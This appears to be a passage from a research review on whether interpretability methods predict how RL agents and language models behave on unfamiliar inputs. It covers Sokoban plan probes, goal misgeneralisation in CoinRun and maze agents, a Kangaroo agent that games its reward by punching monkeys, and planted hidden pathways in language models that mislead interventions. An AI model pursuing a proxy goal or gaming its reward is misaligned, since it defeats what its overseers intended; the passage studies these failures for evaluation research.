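The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between probes. Some vectors evidently disrupt the short route regardless of what they encode, so this control matters. In Sokoban, the trained probes outperformed the random ones in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent uses these representations. Zhang's interventions on Atari simulators had no random-vector control.

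Bush and colleagues also steered the agent towards better play. They built 200 levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that the agent still needs. The agent normally failed all of them, but it solved most when the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving, which gave its network time to extend the plan. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or the one for pushing the box aside, could have the same effect without the wait. Success depended on the layer, and in the second layer the vector for stepping into the corridor worked well while the vector for the box did no better than a random one.

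In similar levels with corridors of different lengths, the agent solved at least half of those with two-square corridors without waiting, but needed three steps of waiting to do the same with 14-square corridors. This fits with the network extending its plan gradually along the corridor. An evaluator who had seen plans grow this way would have had reason to test long corridors.

The researchers also decoded plans in levels unlike the training levels. The network still connected boxes to targets when a level had five or six boxes, and even when the agent was missing from the board, although in some of those levels the plan later disappeared. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples. These examples come from a few hand-built levels and do not provide a success rate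 for unfamiliar levels.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a separately trained agent of the same type and found that the plan is simpler than the probes suggest. They inspected all 96 of its *channels*, each of which holds one number per square, and found 59 that represent planned routes. Erasing the stored values in those channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels, to match the size of the other group, still reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

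Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to make the agent take a different next step. Changing the channels for box movement worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, and using a probe's direction worked in 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They attribute the gap to the probes, which also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Even when an agent uses a concept, a probe may therefore only approximate the agent's representation of it.

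This more exact account also helped Taufeeque and colleagues get the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level. They multiplied the network weights that extend routes by 1.4. This is a single example, but it shows how understanding a mechanism could help repair an agent outside its training conditions.

### When a successful intervention misleads

An intervention can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that a change can easily take activations outside their natural range. Suppose a layer has two activations, and real inputs always give points within a distance of 1 from the origin, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). An intervention that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) creates (1, 1), which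 no real input would produce because it is about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods of intervention.

Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect the later layers, but it can activate a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs and happens to produce the predicted behaviour. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models and tested a method that searches for the most effective intervention. On one task, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways, depending on the set-up. Because Liu planted the pathways, the experiment does not show how common they are in ordinary networks.

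The Sokoban results are probably less vulnerable to this problem, because Bush and colleagues took their vectors from probes fitted to predict the plan and did not search for whatever changed the behaviour most. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to match the new route. But they found that very strong pushes worked less well, and attribute this to activations leaving their usual range.

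### Language models that encode more than they use

Sobotka and colleagues found that steering had a much weaker effect on the language models they studied. They use "belief" to mean the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can decode, and they call the models' failure to act on these beliefs the belief–action gap.

Part of the gap arose because the actions in the two-action games were labelled A and B, and the models favoured the letter A. A model often gave the best reply to the decoded belief a probability above 0.9 when that reply was A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was B. Swapping the labels confirmed that the models favoured the letter rather than the option listed first. An evaluator who checked only the accuracy of the decoded beliefs would have missed this bias.

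The researchers also tried writing the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and reduced the bias towards A, but it did not consistently increase their payoffs. The models apparently have trouble working out the best action even when the prompt contains the relevant information. The gap is smaller in some newer models. In GPT-5.4 mini it largely closed in games with two actions, but not in games with three.

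The word "belief" may overstate what the payoff results show. Those results concern the opponent's strategy, meaning how often the opponent plays each action. A linear predictor given only the record of the game estimated these frequencies almost as well as the probe did. The information was clearly available when the models chose their actions, but the models may have encoded little more than a count of past moves. Sobotka and colleagues also do not determine where in the network the failure occurs.

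The language models learned mainly to predict text and then to follow instructions. Self-play trains the whole network, including the layers that turn a representation into a move, to choose winning moves. Ignoring useful information during training therefore tends to reduce the agent's reward, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap in self-play agents. The Sokoban agent had no opponent, but it also learned from reward, and its actions followed its decoded plans much more reliably. The measures differ, though, because the Sokoban result counts whole levels while the language-model result counts shifts in the probabilities of single choices.

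## Agents that relied on the wrong cue

An agent can use its internal representations consistently and still fail because it learned to follow the wrong cue. This can happen when two cues always occur together in training, like the key and the colour red in the gridworld example. In the cases below, researchers built levels that separated such cues. Some examined the agent's internals before the new levels exposed the failure, and others only afterwards. Only an examination made before the failure is known helps an evaluator who must approve an agent in advance.

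This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation, an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or dies, and consider it potentially more dangerous because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about far worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent one can cause. They use "goal" to mean a description that helps to predict what the agent does. This goal need not correspond to anything in the network, so there may be nothing for a probe to find.

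Koch and colleagues showed in a 20 × 20 gridworld that behaviour alone can separate the two kinds of failure. They generated paths by rule and calculated whether each was better explained by an agent heading for some square or by a simple device reacting only to the cell in front of it. The probability that an agent was heading for a square was 99.99 per cent for paths that led to the goal's old location and 6.7 per cent for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. The calculation quickly becomes unworkable in large environments.

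*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when ordinary training can produce this failure. In its stricter definition of a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls short of the best possible reward for the intended goal by more than a fixed amount *C*. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that accepts any policy within ε of the best average can end with this policy. In deployment, where a larger share β of levels may be distinguishing, its average loss can exceed β*C*. For example, with α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5, a policy that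 loses at most 0.01 on average in training could lose more than 0.45 on average in deployment.

One proposed remedy is to train on levels chosen to maximise the agent's *regret*, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on levels where that goal and the intended one require different behaviour, so the method tends to select those levels. In gridworld experiments, agents trained this way misgeneralised less than agents trained on randomly sampled levels, though some still did.

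### CoinRun before and after the coin moved

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. On new levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it, avoided the hazards and carried on to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to make this failure about two-thirds less frequent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem describes which policies training could produce, and this result suggests that even rare exceptions in the training levels can make the intended policy much more likely.

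Like AlphaZero's, the agent's network produces both a policy and a value estimate. Koch and colleagues compared the value estimates for 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the end wall. To test this, they made the wall passable. An agent with that goal should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases the agent went through and kept moving right, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall.

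An evaluator who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. The policy and the value estimates also draw on the same image-processing layers, so a probe of those layers would not have shown which goal the policy followed. This inspection came after the moved coin had revealed the failure.

A year earlier, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had examined another CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They grouped the activations of a middle layer into a few directions, looked at which images activated each one, and calculated how much each contributed to the value estimate. Some directions responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies. Coins usually raised the estimate and hazards usually lowered it.

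To check this account, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer read a chosen direction. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw direction removed | Left-moving-enemy direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buzzsaw | 0.37 | 12.76 | 0.36 |
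| Enemy moving left | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.69 |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Several causes or other | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Each edit mainly increased the failures that the researchers expected. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in failures caused by enemies moving right. But the edits only partly blinded the agent to the hazards. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them. Removing the buzzsaw direction had only about 39 per cent of that effect, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

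Inspection had supported correct predictions about the edited agents, but only on ordinary levels with the coin in its usual place. The researchers who discovered the coin failure also ran this published agent on their own levels, where it too ignored the coin and touched it only by accident. An evaluator who had read that the agent detects and values coins would probably have expected it to go after the coin.

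Hilton and colleagues had noticed the coincidence behind the failure, which is that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. They pointed out that this makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to the value estimate. In their example, the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate on every ordinary level, but a coin standing alone would add 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second. Hilton and colleagues gave this as a reason to interpret their results cautiously, and did not report a test with the coin elsewhere. Their inspection identified the two cues that a good test would separate, but it did not predict the failure, and anyone who looked closely at the levels could have noticed the same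 cues.

On levels where the coin had been moved, the same inspection method generally showed no positive contribution from the coin to the value estimate, and coins no longer had their own direction. The network may have recognised coins partly by their surroundings. However, these levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may account for some of the change.

Hilton and colleagues also proposed that a network develops features people can interpret only if its training levels are diverse enough. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and had two researchers judge the features. On average, the judges found about 20 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent in those trained on 100,000. Over the same range, the share of unseen levels that the agents completed rose from about 63 to 99 per cent. The judges could sometimes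 guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and Hilton and colleagues regard the idea as highly unproven. Even if it is right, interpretable features do not guarantee robustness. The agent that ignored displaced coins had mostly interpretable features and had trained on varied levels, but the coin was always at the end of those levels.

### Does a CoinRun agent represent the coin at all?

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to reduce the failure by letting a CoinRun agent ask for help. When it asked, an expert agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins chose the next action. In one approach, the agent asked when its own action probabilities were uncertain, which happened mostly at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. In another, it asked when a detector flagged either the game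 image or the agent's internal features as unusual. None of these methods did better than asking at random times.

To find out how much better help-seeking could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two help-seeking policies directly on the levels with displaced coins. One received the raw image, and the other received the agent's internal features. The table shows the percentage of steps on which each policy asked for help.

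| Input to the help-seeking policy | Coin present | Coin absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw image | 11.4 | 0 |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1 | 13.4 |

The policy with the raw image asked only when the coin was present. The other tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was in these levels. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, which would explain why the earlier methods failed. Both policies collected far more coins than those methods, so an evaluator could not have told from the score that one was responding to ledges.

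This is indirect evidence of a missing concept, because nobody trained a probe to detect the coin. Asking at ledges already earned a high reward, so learning to use a faint coin signal would have added little, even if the features contained one. The choice of layer may also matter, because a network could detect the coin in a middle layer and discard it later, as AlphaZero seems to do with some threats. Trinh and colleagues' input detector used the network's second-to-last layer, and the help-seeking policy probably received the same features. Hilton and colleagues found their coin direction in the third of five convolutional layers. The two studies examined different agents, and probing every layer of one agent would help to show whether the coin signal is lost in later layers. Trinh and colleagues also knew about the failure from the start, so they were explaining it after the fact.

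### Cheese, corners and colours in mazes

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a related agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, this agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

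They collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes, which removes about 38 per cent of the errors. The three distances were:

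- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when each distance was shorter. An agent that planned efficiently would choose based on the number of steps, not the straight-line distance from the decision square. But the straight-line distance also helped to predict the agent's choice, which suggests that the agent is drawn to cheese that looks close. These predictions needed no activations, but they needed thousands of runs in mazes with displaced cheese, and an evaluator who had done those runs would already have seen the failure.

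Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. They inspected 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese's position. To test whether the agent uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

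A second test gave a weaker result. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the cheese location was random and by 0.88 per cent when the location was the same. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the corresponding changes were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The 11 cheese channels therefore seem to carry other information that also affects the agent's moves.

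The researchers also raised a single activation out of 32,768, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen target, and the agent often went towards that part of the maze. Moving the cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese's location.

A probe for the cheese's location would very probably succeed on this agent, and the interventions show that the agent uses this information. Yet the agent failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes. An evaluator who knew only that the agent represents and uses the cheese's location could not have predicted these failures, because they depend on how the policy weighs the cheese against the corner.

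"Go to the top-right corner" only approximately describes the agent's other goal. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* reports a later test in a maze with no walls and no cheese. If the agent's goal were simply to reach the corner, it should have headed there from every square, but it did not do so consistently.

Some agents follow a cue that people would not think to name. In another maze experiment, Koch and colleagues found that an agent trained on a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem, which suggests that it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this kind of preference by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. In their main experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour.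 Most chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem.

The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent that has learned to seek high green values will go to the green line, which can look like a preference for shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this explanation by comparing each agent's choices in two tests on black backgrounds. The agents' preferences between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and a red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

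The agents within each experiment differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels, so inspecting one agent would not reveal which colour channel the next would rely on. Of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. An evaluator's list of concepts might well include "yellow" and "line", but probably not "high green values", a cue that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found through behavioural tests alone.

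### A Pong agent that watched its opponent

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied it with agents called SCoBots, which make decisions using only concepts that people can read. A SCoBot works in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size.
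2. Functions written by people compute relations between objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, uses these properties and relations to choose an action.

The researchers first train a small neural network for the third stage and then fit the tree to imitate it. The finished agent uses the tree to make its decisions.

In the Pong agent's tree, decisions depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation above 99 per cent between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle, because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a short delay. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle the more reliable cue.

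To test this account, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The performance of both the SCoBot and ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. The researchers had also made importance maps for the deep agents, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision. These maps did not reveal that the agents could not play without seeing the opponent. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be attending to the right things.

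In this case, the researchers inspected the agent before testing it, and the inspection correctly suggested what would break it. This led them to repair the agent by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training it again. The new agent could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent. This kind of repair is safe only if the agent does not need the removed concept. A player can win at Pong without seeing the opponent, by hitting steep shots that are hard to return, but this would not be true of every game.

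Delfosse and colleagues also found a failure caused by the reward itself. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a captive young kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch. They pursued exactly what they were rewarded for, so this is not goal misgeneralisation. An extra reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo corrected the behaviour.

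### A policy that people can read

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes SYMPOL, a training method that learns a decision tree directly from reward. The researchers applied it to DistShift, a small gridworld where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding lava. During training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved.

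The agent solved this level consistently, but its tree contained no rule for finding the goal. It had learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. The researchers concluded that it had not learned the intended task. When they then moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural-network agents failed in the same way. A new tree, trained with the goal and lava in random positions, included rules for recognising the goal and moving into it, and it solved the altered levels.

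As in Pong, the researchers identified the problem from the policy before a test confirmed it. But DistShift's designers built it to test for misgeneralisation, so the researchers already had good reason to suspect a fixed route. The paper argues that detecting the problem without a readable policy would require other tools or complex test cases. That seems overstated here, since the test only involved moving the goal and the lava.

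### Built-in concepts compared with probing

A readable tree contains every rule the agent uses, so if no rule refers to the ball, and no other concept carries the same information, the ball cannot affect the agent's decision. Even an accurate probe for the ball in a deep Pong agent could not show whether the ball affects that agent's decisions. In the five-premise argument, the tree gives direct evidence on whether the agent uses a concept and how the policy turns it into a move.

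However, this advantage applies only if the tree itself is the agent. Researchers often train a neural network and then fit a tree to imitate it, and the imitation can be poor. The SYMPOL paper compares the reward of each trained model with that of the version finally used, measuring the difference in standard deviations, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. The difference was between 2.5 and 3.4 for three conventional ways of producing a tree after training, and close to zero for SYMPOL. An evaluator who reads an imitation tree as an explanation of the original network may be reading rules that the network does not follow.

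Readable policies can also perform worse. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, SYMPOL averaged −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. It did better on simpler gridworlds, including one where it scored 0.953 against the network's 0.760. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), a doctoral thesis that also covers SYMPOL, notes that tree-based models struggle with complex inputs such as images and text. With guidance from people, SCoBots roughly matched or outperformed deep agents on nine Atari games, but they received nearly perfect descriptions of the objects, taken from the game's memory. When the researchers simulated errors in these descriptions, neural-network versions of the agents still learned well on every game but Kangaroo. SCoBots currently lack the concepts needed for maze games such as Ms. Pac-Man.

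As with probing, someone also has to choose the concepts in advance. If the SCoBot's designers had left out the opponent's paddle, the agent could not have relied on it, but they had no reason to leave it out until they saw the tree. A readable rule alone does not show when it will fail. "Move towards the height of the opponent's paddle" is a good rule in ordinary Pong, and Delfosse and colleagues had to find out why it worked before they could see that hiding the opponent would break it.

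An evaluator who must assess a finished network and cannot replace it with a tree can still probe it. A readable agent trained on the same task could also help by suggesting tests. In both Pong and DistShift, the test suggested by the readable agent also exposed the failure in ordinary neural networks. Two cases are not much evidence, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that even agents trained in the same way can rely on different cues. The evaluator would therefore have to run the test on the network itself, and a network that passed could still rely on some other cue.

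## Forecasts of generalisation from a model's internals

The most direct tests of whether a model's internals can forecast its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs use language-style models, not game-playing agents. Such forecasts are badly needed, because researchers have repeatedly been surprised by how language models generalise and still rely on heuristics from earlier experiments to predict it (*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, 2026). In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. As in the red-key gridworld, two rules fit the training data and only certain new inputs separate them. The researchers examined each model's internals on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones.

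### Counting brackets or nesting them

For a string of *n* brackets, let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first *j*, and c(j) the number of closing ones. The counting rule accepts the string if the totals match:

o(n) = c(n).

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before one has opened:

o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position *j*.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The unfamiliar test set held 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as `())(()`. The counting rule accepts this string because it has three opening and three closing brackets. The nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket has no matching opening bracket, which makes the running difference o(j) − c(j) negative at that point (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0). The table also includes a third rule, which accepts any string that begins with an opening bracket.

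| String | Kind of data | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(()())` | familiar | accept | accept | accept |
| `(())))` | familiar | reject | reject | accept |
| `())(()` | unfamiliar | accept | reject | accept |
| `))((()` | unfamiliar | accept | reject | reject |

The 270 models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They differed in number of layers (one to three), number of attention heads, strength of *weight decay* (a penalty on large parameters), random starting weights and order of training data. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings but diverged on unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six models accepted every unfamiliar string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had a single layer. Another 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of the unfamiliar strings, but only three rejected them all,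 so most "nesting" models follow the nesting rule only approximately. Changing only the starting weights or the data order moved the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

Eighteen models followed the first-symbol rule on the unfamiliar strings. They rejected about 55 per cent of these strings, the same share that begins with a closing bracket. On familiar data, the rule accepts half of the strings it should reject and would be right only about 75 per cent of the time, so the models must have been doing something else there. All 18 had one layer and trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. An evaluator who had worked out both intended rules and checked every familiar answer would still not have expected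 the models to behave this way on unfamiliar strings.

Li and colleagues based their forecasts on attention heads. A head assigns a weight to each position in the input, which determines how much information it takes from that position. The researchers recorded the weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. A head *tracks violations* in a string if a single threshold on its weights separates the positions with a negative running difference from all the others. In `())(()`, only the third bracket has a negative running difference, so the head would have to give it either more weight than any other bracket or less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position, and predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

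This can work because the two rules reach the same answer on every familiar string by different steps. A model that checks nesting has to register where the running difference became negative, but a model that counts does not. Many of the familiar strings that both rules reject contain such positions, so the two models can differ in their activations before they differ in any answer. The gridworld has no such intermediate quantity.

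Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. Of the models that rejected most of these strings, 68 per cent had the head. Li and colleagues also tested several predictors on models not used to fit them. A predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

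| Predictor | Random selection of held-out models | Models from a held-out training setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With a random selection, a model's depth, number of heads and weight decay predicted its rule better than its internals did. In the last column, the models in each test group shared the same depth and weight decay. Of these settings, only the number of heads could differ, and it makes no significant difference to the rule, so forecasts from training settings were almost certain to score near 0.5. The column is still useful because an evaluator may face an agent trained in a way nobody has studied. The internals did help there, but a score of 0.75 means ranking a pair of models wrongly about a quarter of the time.

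A second task gave similar results. Li and colleagues studied 79 larger language models that turn statements into questions. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds. In the familiar sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" An attention head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted that a model would follow the second rule, with a score of 0.76. Training settings could not have predicted which rule a model would follow, because all the models shared them.

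### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues also tested whether the bracket models use these heads by making every head spread its attention equally over all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings rose or fell sharply, depending on the type of head.

*Violation-detecting* heads always give most weight to the violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the intervention, which suggests that the heads help to implement it. *Sign-matching* heads give most weight to the violations only if the string ends with a negative running difference. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the intervention, so the heads had been suppressing the rule, even though their presence predicts that a model will follow it. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching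 heads are side effects of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In the question task, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

The suppression finding concerns heads that the researchers classified by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the unfamiliar ones. When the researchers classified heads by familiar strings alone, as a forecaster must, disabling either type tended to weaken nesting. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but gives less reason to think that the heads a forecaster could identify usually do so.

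It also reports that, across the models, the effect of disabling attention on accuracy for familiar inputs had a correlation of only 0.24 with the effect on accuracy for unfamiliar ones. A network may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs and fail elsewhere. If disabling a concept in a game-playing agent doesn't change its play in ordinary games, the agent may still need that concept in unusual positions.

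### Predicting single answers from causal features

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. They tried to predict whether each answer from a language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be correct. In their tests, features that play a causal role in producing the answer predicted correctness more reliably under distribution shift than features that only correlate with correctness.

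Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, requires knowing roughly how the model solves the task. In one task, the model reads that Anna and Ben were working at a shop and that Ben decided to give a book to someone, and must output the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that such models compute whether the answer is the first or the second name. Here it is Anna, the first. The researchers copy the activations that carry this information into a run on another sentence, in which Clara and David are working and Clara gives the book. The model normally answers "David", but after the copying it should answer "Clara". If this works across many sentences, the model has probably computed the position correctly, and the method predicts that its answer to the sentence about Anna and Ben is correct.

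Huang and colleagues compared this with two more familiar approaches. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own output. The other trains a linear probe for correctness on the activations at the last token of the prompt, regardless of what those activations do. They changed each of five tasks in two ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typing errors or translating names. The model's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points. The table shows one change for each task. The scores again run from 0.5 for guessing to 1, and the confidence column gives the best of four versions.

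| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a price within a given range? | new currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name is not repeated? | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? | examples all from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
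| Obeying an order not to recognise Harry Potter | reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. On the price task with dollar signs, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, so a choice based on familiar data alone would have favoured the probe. With a different currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86.

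These gaps arise partly because a probe is being compared with a much more elaborate procedure. A fairer test of causal features keeps the type of probe the same and changes only which activations it uses. In three of the tasks, the causally relevant activations are not at the last token. Over the six changed settings for these tasks, probes averaged 0.70 on the last token and 0.81 on the causal activations. The choice of activations therefore affects how well a probe performs, although the the causal probe's score also fell to 0.69 when the currency changed.

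The method requires prior knowledge of the mechanism, and its advantage was smaller on the exam questions, which share little beyond the multiple-choice format. A version that compared the model's first output tokens, instead of its final yes or no, scored only 0.62 after the currency change. Some activations in early layers predicted correctness poorly despite strong causal effects, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not it answers correctly.

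### How both results can hold

Li and colleagues predict which of many models will follow a rule. A by-product of training can help predict this without causing it, as long as the training that produces the rule also tends to produce the by-product. They draw a comparison with genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers but is not thought to cause it. Huang and colleagues instead predict which of a single model's answers will be wrong. If an error occurs because the usual computation breaks down on a particular input, the activations that carry out that computation are the natural place to look for signs of the error.

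Li and colleagues use only familiar strings, so they could in principle make their forecast before anyone has written an unfamiliar one, whereas Huang and colleagues need the activations that the model produces on the changed input itself. Huang and colleagues' method could flag a doubtful answer while a model is in use, but an evaluator could not have used it to learn beforehand that a new currency symbol would cause trouble. Li and colleagues' forecasts are therefore closer to what is needed for approval before deployment, even though Huang and colleagues' scores are mostly higher.

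Neither correlational nor interventional evidence necessarily holds under new conditions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a correlation shows only that activations and behaviour go together in the data examined, and that an intervention shows only its effect under the conditions tested. A correlational predictor may also work in one population of models and fail in the next, as the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 suggests.

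Causal explanations also have a limitation, because researchers usually derive them from a model's successes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Mark Zhang (2026) tested *circuits*, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour when the rest is disabled. On the repeated-name task, circuits for the language model GPT-2 small gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts the full model gets right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it gets wrong. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results, since their method only has to detect that the usual mechanism has broken down, not predict what the model will answer instead. Evaluators often need to predict the model's behaviour as well, because getting stuck and misgeneralising a goal are very different failures.

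### What a test with game-playing agents would need

The red-key gridworld could be adapted for a comparable study. Researchers would train several hundred agents on levels where every key is red, and keep those that earn nearly the maximum reward on new levels of the same kind. The scores need to be similar because a forecast could otherwise succeed by picking out the weaker agents. The agents must also behave differently on the distinguishing levels, because if nearly all go for the red ball, there is little to forecast. Li and colleagues produced such differences by varying depth and weight decay. Producing them in agents might also require a few training levels that break the link between key and colour.

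Testing a predictor requires many agents because each agent counts as one case, however many levels it plays. If 50 agents follow each rule and a predictor scores 0.75, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85. With five agents for each rule, the interval would include 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

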